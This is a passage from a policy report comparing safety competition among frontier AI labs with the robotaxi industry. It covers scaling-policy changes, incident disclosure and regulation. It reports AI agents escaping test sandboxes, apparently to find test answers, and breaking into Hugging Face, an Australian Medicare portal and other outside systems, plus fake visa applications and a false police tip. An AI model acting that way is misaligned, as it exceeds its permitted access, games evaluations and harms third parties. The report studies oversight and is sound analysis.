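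Anthropic also weakened a promise about the future but left its existing safeguards in place. Since May 2025, it has used filters and other protections to stop people from using its models to make biological or chemical weapons, and it still commits to keeping protections at least that strong. It has dropped its unilateral commitment to security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models, and now only recommends such security for the whole industry.

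How much was lost when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause depends on whether it would ever have paused. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation. But they also doubted that Anthropic would have kept the promise, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but credits it for admitting this instead of quietly breaking them later.

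Williams and Freund worry more that other labs, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The most obvious possible example is OpenAI's rewrite, announced six months later, though OpenAI attributed it instead to a breach by one of its own models and the growing capabilities of another.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

A written clause shows what a lab is willing to consider, but the lab may loosen its practice without invoking it. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. According to OpenAI's framework, new training methods let the company release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. This may explain the shorter reviews. Competition may be why OpenAI wanted to release models so often, but the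 framework's explanation does not involve any particular competitor's loose practice.

Evidence about release dates is more specific. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor in a post on X and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He did not say whether OpenAI would shorten any tests, and he was responding to how good DeepSeek's model was, not to how carefully the company had tested it.

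Other labs have published safety information late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Both companies may have been rushing to keep up with competitors, but neither said it was copying a rival, and a company that doesn't publish a report may still have run the tests.

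OpenAI also narrowed its framework in 2025 by removing persuasion, which includes the use of AI for political manipulation. It said this risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and would be handled through other policies. In 2026, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, it doesn't link the decision to another lab's actions.

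### OpenAI slows down Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened safeguards on Astra, a model it was still developing, which is the opposite of what downward pressure predicts. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay may have been the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

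Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also began to require continuous monitoring when it trained its most capable models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and needs about 20% more computing power. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power to make its models more capable.

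OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these steps to the evidence about Astra, rapid progress in the company's research, and an incident in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. There is no sign that a rival's safety practice influenced either the lapse in monitoring or the steps OpenAI took afterward.

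In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, and said the company had delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening protections. The framework is stricter, calling for a halt to further development at that threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The partial delay was not a clear breach, because OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical when it slowed down. But it shows that the effect of such a rule depends heavily on when a lab decides that a model has reached the threshold.

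No lab is known to have formally invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it had used its clause. Anthropic has said that reckless rivals had not yet forced the choice on it, which implies that it never used its old clause either. But a lab has less need of an exception when it has made few commitments. Anthropic removed its promise to pause before any rival's conduct had tested it, and OpenAI can consider other companies' safeguards in its ordinary decisions.

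### Do careful labs pull others up?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety. It hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which labs have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards, and it says this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later introduced comparable filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks and say the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

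OpenAI's documents provide better evidence of influence than the timing does, because a company gains little by crediting a competitor. In footnotes to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The influence therefore did not come only from the lab with the most cautious reputation. This looks more like learning than competition, since OpenAI did not need to fear losing customers because of Meta's criteria.

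The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy that introduced those reports also contained the wider escape clause. OpenAI published its own clause six months later. No evidence shows that OpenAI copied Anthropic's, but if labs treat each other's frameworks as models, they may borrow the exceptions along with the safeguards.

OpenAI credits the non-profit METR with introducing the idea of responsible scaling policies, and METR was promoting the idea to more than one lab. So some of the labs might have written frameworks even if Anthropic had not gone first.

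The race to the top was not very fast either. Meta published its safety framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic published its own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta had promised governments that it would publish one before the February summit in Paris. That public deadline explains the timing better than competition with Anthropic does. A careful lab's example can encourage others to improve, but it cannot make the slowest labs do so, and those labs matter most because one lab's disaster could harm everyone.

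Having a framework is also weak evidence that a company is careful, because the 12 companies could all have one and still differ widely in how they test models and what they do with the results.

Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a limited commitment to the race to the top. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This should help inexpensive safeguards spread. It may have less effect on a safeguard such as OpenAI's monitoring, which has a 20% overhead, because Anthropic might decide that the same protection would cost it more than it costs OpenAI.

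### The calls for pacing in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace frontier AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. In an open letter, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

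Anthropic's call is consistent with its February decision, because a lab can think slowing down alone is pointless or harmful and still want everyone to slow down together. But a company commits to very little by publicly supporting a joint slowdown until someone defines what it must give up.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested such a definition. The Next Web reported that they wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

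Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A lab could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

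The objection is serious because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep pacing themselves only if each can quickly detect when the other speeds up. It would also suit a lab that did not want to be bound. Kaplan's decision to publish figures is evidence against that motive, though a workable alternative measure would be stronger evidence.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter labs from cooperating on safety, and proposes legal protections for them. Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on this in 2024. If the labs do not make an agreement, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the law or a lack of will prevented it.

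### Which lab is the risk-tolerant one?

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's argument about the labs with the weakest protections both refer to careless developers elsewhere, without naming any. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, criticised Anthropic, the lab best known for caution. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web, because Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The signatories, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week, included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

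Under its policy, Anthropic judges risk by whether its models have good safeguards and whether the world would be safer if the company stopped. According to the statement, racing towards a dangerous technology is a risk in itself, however carefully a company tests each model. Both standards fit the meaning of risk tolerance used for self-driving cars, where a company could take more risk by cutting its tests or by expanding before fixing known faults.

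Anthropic's defence depends on a claim about what would happen without the company. In Gan's model, one lab stopping alone does some good, but the three labs are identical, so the model cannot test whether the field would lose something if the most careful lab stopped. The weakness of the defence is that any lab can use it. If OpenAI and Anthropic each believe that the other would be the worse leader, both will keep racing, and the race can be dangerous even if neither is unusually reckless.

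These two labs at least discuss the problem openly. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Experts in a companion study had ranked this risk among the most severe. The sample left out several leading labs because they are not listed.

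Felstead quotes a different kind of competitor clause from OpenAI's charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was both ahead and careful enough to trust.

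## Have incidents at one AI lab brought rules on all of them?

On 9 October 2026, the Trump administration told every AI company to report incidents involving its models immediately. Earlier that day, Anthropic had told officials that its models had used government systems without permission. No other industry-wide demand has followed so directly from one lab's conduct. After the year's other incidents, officials mostly relied on existing laws and inquiries, or sped up rules they had already planned.

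### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January.

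These measures targeted only Musk's companies and came within about a month. Officials could act quickly because they already had laws on harmful online content, the images were public, and it was obvious which system had produced them. As with Cruise, they did not need a new rule to act against the company at fault.

Britain also tightened the rules for everyone, but it had started before the scandal. In 2025, Parliament made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, and in December ministers announced a ban on AI "nudification" tools. Ministers then brought the 2025 law into force within weeks of the Grok images. The scandal therefore affected the timing of British rules more than their content. Other developers had little to change if their image generators already refused to make such images.

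### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website became public three months after it happened. On 19 June 2026, the agent was researching medical spending while running internally at OpenAI, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

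The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
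| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | News of the breach is public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, so it may not have known about it for most of the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. The government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where no one noticed it for almost 36 hours, and officials then took days to tell the prime minister's office.

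Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed.

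Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and the government plans a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. The law would presumably bind every developer, so this may become a case of regulatory spillover, though the law would come more than six months after the Medicare breach. Information Age describes the incident as giving the government "more fuel" for the law, which suggests that ministers already wanted one. But the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. Ministers changed course sometime in the next year, and the breach and similar disclosures about other models may have contributed.

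### Models that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The models were apparently looking for the answers to the test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. Meta reported an incident in early August. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth of its own, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies'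 systems.

This sequence is good evidence that one lab can learn from another's failure, because Anthropic had little to gain by crediting a rival and looked for a specific fault that the rival had just revealed. The later disclosures by Meta and Google are consistent with this, but their timing alone does not show that they followed Anthropic's example.

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner. Anthropic explained in its September assessment that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

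Members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August. In a later letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, which Anthropic's first reply had not answered. They also noted that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run, and asked whether Anthropic would do something comparable until the non-profit METR had finished an independent review. The members were using OpenAI's precaution as a standard for questioning its competitor, which puts upward pressure on safety. But they were only questioning one company, not setting rules for all labs.

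The federal government began to act before any of these disclosures. Trump issued an executive order on frontier models at the start of June, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month, the government restricted foreign use of Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled them for all users. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classifies the episode as a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody had reported any harm. So the government was willing to restrict a single lab over what its models might do.

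### The demand of 9 October

The incidents that led to a demand on every company were minor compared with the breach of Hugging Face. According to the State Department, one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public online form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not hack the department's systems. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

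Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the government about two weeks later. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force on AI, responded on the day Anthropic contacted it. Its leaders called the use of government systems "fraudulent" and told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, which they said was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

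The causal link between Anthropic's disclosure and the task force's demand on the industry is unusually clear. The task force cited the disclosure in the same statement as the demand, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) also reported that the visa applications had spurred the task force's first action. But the previous two months of disclosures from several labs also contributed. Without them, a first report of 20 fake visa applications might have attracted little attention.

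It is less clear that the demand is a rule, because the task force did not specify a penalty or explain how it would enforce the requirement. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It commissioned a report on AI risks, and one of its vice-chairs is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

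The task force acted within a day, while NHTSA took years to issue its crash-reporting order. But NHTSA could punish companies that ignored its order, and the task force had no comparable power to enforce its demand.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. The public disclosures therefore cannot have started the inquiry, but they have influenced what the agency is looking for.

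On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to make executives testify, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

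Like the investigations into Grok, the subpoenas apply a general law to particular companies, and any penalty would fall on the company that violated it. They are not a finding that either company broke the law. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

This kind of law can create more legal risk for a company that advertises its caution. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A deception case needs a misleading claim or omission, and a lab that has published hundreds of pages about its safeguards has given investigators more claims to check than one that has promised almost nothing. The lab that promised little could still face a case about unfair practices.

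### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
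- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from all of these people.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the task force in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

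These deadlines are easier to meet than they sound. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that a company can meet the auditing deadline just by hiring an auditor, because there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The pledges are also still voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties and, according to Gan's analysis, has no penalties and no limit on speed. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six signatories.

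Mascellino links one clause of the accord, on models that enter outside systems, to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Those three companies' failures therefore influenced a promise that three others also made. According to Walker, most of the other terms resemble what the companies were already doing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the deal as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord added little work for companies that already had internal controls and outside evaluators. It could matter more to a signatory that had neglected them, if someone checks whether it complies.

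### Three state laws that came first

The binding American rules on frontier labs come from three states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements:

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
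| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

None of the three laws can be a response to the 2026 test incidents. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of OpenAI's disclosure. But lawmakers had almost certainly settled the text before that month, because the legislature normally finishes its main session in May. Grok's images are also an unlikely cause, because these laws are mainly about catastrophic risks.

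The laws require the kind of safety framework that Anthropic had introduced voluntarily. If one developer's conduct influenced the laws, it was this precaution rather than an incident. A careful company's practice can therefore spread to its competitors by becoming law, even if competition alone would not have spread it.

The laws might have done little about the Medicare breach. OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the breach to tell Services Australia. That is well beyond both states' deadlines, but the deadlines apply to reports to state officials, not to the owner of a hacked website. California also defines a critical safety incident largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent that read files on a statistics portal and hurt no one would probably not have met the definition.

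### Does it pay to stay silent?

A lab that discovers an incident has to weigh what it would lose by disclosing it against the chance that someone else will find out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lab would lose 10 units through legal fees, lost customers and bad publicity if it disclosed the incident, and 50 if it were caught hiding it. It would then expect to lose less by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Even a severe penalty for concealment may therefore not be enough to get labs to disclose incidents if outsiders rarely discover them.

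Outsiders seem to have missed several of the 2026 incidents. Services Australia began investigating its portal only after OpenAI emailed it, almost three months after the breach. The State Department had been receiving visa applications since May when Anthropic told it in October that a model had sent them. The labs could perhaps have kept these incidents quiet. Cruise had much less chance of doing so because its crash happened on a public street.

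But a lab that stays silent about an incident risks having others reveal it. Many employees may know about the incident, and state laws increasingly protect those who report one. Outside testers can also publish their own findings, as the UK AI Security Institute did. In September 2026, Axios revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of which they had not disclosed. Once an incident is known, the lab can also be criticised for the delay. Albanese objected to OpenAI's slowness as well as to the breach.

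So far, labs have received little visible credit for disclosing incidents quickly. Anthropic published its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and 11 days later members of Congress sent it an oversight letter, though they thanked it for promising to investigate further. In October, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day, although OpenAI had been much slower to tell the Australian government about a breach. The subpoenas are weak evidence that the FTC was punishing candour, because its inquiry began before the disclosures and these are two of the most prominent AI companies.

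Some officials also distrust companies' motives for talking about danger. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force, said AI companies were trying to panic the public into supporting regulations that would keep out smaller competitors. A lab that publishes an alarming incident may therefore face suspicion about its motives as well as an investigation.

The demand of 9 October could reduce this disadvantage by getting every lab to report. If the government enforces it, a candid lab will no longer stand out. If it doesn't, most of the bad news about the industry will come from the labs that comply, and those that ignore the demand will look safer than they are.

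The incidents also make it harder to tell careful labs from careless ones. Anthropic is well known for its caution, yet its disclosures led to the demand on the other labs. Some of the risk was deliberate, because measuring how dangerous a model could be without safeguards requires removing them. Relying on an outside partner to keep such a model off the internet, without checking that the partner had done so, is harder to defend. The evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts, but the company looked for it only after a rival's disclosure. Uber had likewise recorded its safety drivers but rarely watched the video.

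Anthropic then ran a much wider search, in which Claude reviewed all 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Outsiders can't compare that result with the record of a lab that has announced nothing, because that lab may have had no incidents or may never have looked. A regulator that judged labs by the number of incidents they reported would penalise the ones that searched hardest.

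## Which lessons from self-driving cars apply to AI labs, and what could protect careful developers?

When California suspended Cruise's permits, the company had to take its driverless cars off the road immediately. Officials who think an AI model is unsafe usually have no permit to suspend, because labs can release most models without approval. Several other differences between the industries affect how much pressure a careless lab puts on careful ones and how easily regulators can correct it.

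### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Because AI labs don't need permits to operate, one lab's carelessness is more likely to put pressure on others to lower their safety standards. Regulators can end a careless robotaxi company's head start overnight by suspending its permit, whereas a careless lab normally keeps its lead until officials show that it has broken an existing law. The US government restricted foreign use of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, but that was an exceptional measure.

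David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, opposes what he calls "a DMV for AI", warning that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval (Fortune, 2026). Robotaxi permits give some idea of the delay. The CPUC took 42 days to approve Waymo's 2024 expansion. A wait of that length would matter more to an AI lab whose rivals release new models every few months than to a robotaxi company that opens in a few cities a year.

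Robotaxi crashes are also easier to learn from than many AI harms. They are fairly frequent, investigators know which car was involved, and human driving provides a baseline. But some AI harms are similar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Regulators can respond to many of these much as they do to crashes.

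Other harms build up across many companies' systems, so nobody can tell which developer caused them. A careful lab then cannot show customers what its caution prevented, which makes it harder to compete on safety and leaves the lab more exposed to pressure to lower its standards. Grey and Segerie point out that, in the worst case, humanity would be unable to learn from the disaster, so corrective regulation would come too late.

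The public might react more strongly to a serious AI accident than to a robotaxi crash. Bauranov, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites research suggesting that people tolerate voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He considers the risk of riding in a robotaxi closer to involuntary because passengers do not control the car. The victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack would have even less choice, so an attack traced to one lab might lead to new rules for all labs.

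Recalling an AI model can be easier than recalling a car, or it can be impossible. Waymo needed 12 days to install its school-bus fix across its fleet, while a lab that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it immediately. But if a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, so only a rule that applies before publication can prevent harm from an unsafe model. An unsafe open model also puts lasting pressure on careful labs, because they can argue that their own safeguards achieve little while copies of it remain available.

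National borders shield robotaxi companies from foreign competitors much more than they shield AI labs. A Baidu car in Wuhan cannot pick up a passenger in Phoenix, but a Chinese model can serve an American customer over the internet. Pressure to lower safety standards therefore crosses borders more easily than regulation does. Sacks argues that an approval agency would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints.

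That argument is weaker if Chinese labs advance partly by copying, because a leader that slowed down would also give them less to copy. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says they are only months behind American companies and that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, helps them keep up. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

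### Three lessons from the same history

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered both industries, argues in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* (2024) that a productive debate about safety "needs to get specific". He opens with a 2016 article about a survey that asked whether a self-driving car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle. The accidents that followed did not resemble that dilemma. Uber's software kept reclassifying a pedestrian, and a Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

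The AI incidents of 2026 support Lee's advice, because some had mundane causes, such as a test environment mistakenly left connected to the internet, which a lab can check for. However, specific precautions work best against failures that someone has already imagined, and neither Uber nor Cruise had foreseen its failure.

*What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, January 2025) compared the mood in AI to that of the self-driving industry in 2018. That year Waymo announced plans to buy up to 62,000 minivans, but eight years later its whole fleet numbered about 4,000 cars. AI has not stalled in the same way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. AI labs can't count on the years of unplanned delay that gave self-driving developers time to improve safety.

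Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, writing for R Street, think the main mistake with self-driving cars was too much caution. They want policy to be guided by real-world results instead of "speculative fears", and they point out that delaying a safer technology also leads to deaths. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how labs train, evaluate and launch leading models. They also praise China for treating self-driving cars as a strategic industry with a consistent national policy, though that policy included the 2026 permit freeze.

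Relying on results works reasonably well for cars because a mistake usually harms a few people and evidence accumulates with each mile driven. Waymo built its good record in stages, starting with safety drivers. Relying on results also requires someone to collect them, and much of the public evidence on robotaxis exists because NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes. For AI labs, the state laws that R Street would override are the ones that require incident reports. If Congress blocked those laws without replacing them, officials would have fewer results to rely on.

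Missy Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly unless governments regulate them and the industry has clear standards. Uber's conduct fits that prediction, but Waymo's fits it less well, because no rule required the expensive sensors and mapping it kept.

Cummings also observes that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software estimated the bus's position using the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The software had also discarded a correct lidar reading. Such an error can stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes it, and by then every car may have it.

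She wants agencies to set operating limits and issue permits for AI, but in 2023 she called a ban, or even a pause, irresponsible. Her claim that language models can't exercise judgement under uncertainty is out of date, but her point about incentives doesn't depend on it, and neither does her warning that governments employ too few people who understand the technology. A permit from an agency that could not evaluate a model would falsely reassure the public.

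R Street's approach suits small, frequent and reversible harms, while Cummings's operating limits are better suited to capabilities that could cause a disaster. Lee's demand for specifics applies to both, because a limit is of little use until someone defines which capability it covers and how to test for it.

### What each protection would do

| Measure | Route it acts on | How a risk-tolerant lab could evade it | Cost to a careful lab |
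|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the lab that failed | Reduces downward pressure and regulatory spillover | Hide incidents or move abroad | Low, unless its own candour makes it the first target |
| Shared incident investigation | Increases learning | Avoid looking for incidents, or classify them as minor | Staff time and some loss of secrecy |
| A legal minimum for all | Reduces downward pressure | Meet the letter of the rule, stay below its size threshold or operate abroad | Delay and paperwork |
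| Liability | Reduces downward pressure and rewards differentiation | Hold few assets or make the cause hard to prove | Insurance, and lawsuits that cite its own promises |
| Mutual inspection | Increases learning and reduces reputational spillover | Refuse to join, or show inspectors only its released models | Exposure of trade secrets to competitors |

### Sanctions on the lab that failed

A sanction aimed at one company makes recklessness less profitable. If Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race is extended to include a follower that is less concerned about disaster, the leader could keep more precautions when the follower has more to lose, as it would if it expected a sanction. American officials have mostly used this approach with self-driving cars, and Waymo continued to grow while Cruise was suspended.

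Officials would first need the power to stop a particular model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for this. Even with that power in place, a risk-tolerant lab could move, as Uber did when it left California for Arizona, or publish its model's weights before officials acted.

The main danger for a careful lab is being penalized for what it discloses. Smaller penalties for incidents that a lab reports promptly would reduce that danger, but they should not excuse serious negligence.

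### Investigating incidents together

In aviation, one airline's accident can change what every airline does. Bauranov proposes the same for robotaxis, whose operators have repeated one another's errors. Under a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's directives, a regulator would describe an unsafe behaviour and set a deadline. Every operator would have to test for the behaviour and show that it had fixed any problem, but could choose how.

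After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a similar directive could have required every AI lab to check whether its own tests had reached outside systems. Anthropic checked voluntarily, but a directive would also have covered labs that preferred not to.

Near misses are just as important, because a lab can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own confidentially to NASA, which does not license pilots. A similar system for AI would let labs share failures without the bad publicity that now follows disclosure. Labs would often have good evidence to share, since they can keep transcripts of what their models did, just as self-driving cars record their crashes.

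Bauranov reports that aviation's fatal accident rate fell from 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s to 0.1 in the 1970s. Better engines, instruments and navigation must have contributed, so shared investigation cannot explain the whole decline. Dahlin and Baum's study of railroads is more direct evidence that outside investigation helps.

Aviation also shows the limits of this approach. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. An industry can improve in response to crashes if it can recover from them. Investigation would protect people from an AI catastrophe only if smaller incidents gave warning of it.

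### A legal minimum for all labs

A common rule most directly counters the pressure to lower safety standards, because each lab knows that its competitors must follow it too. Gan's model also suggests that such a rule can achieve far more than one lab's restraint.

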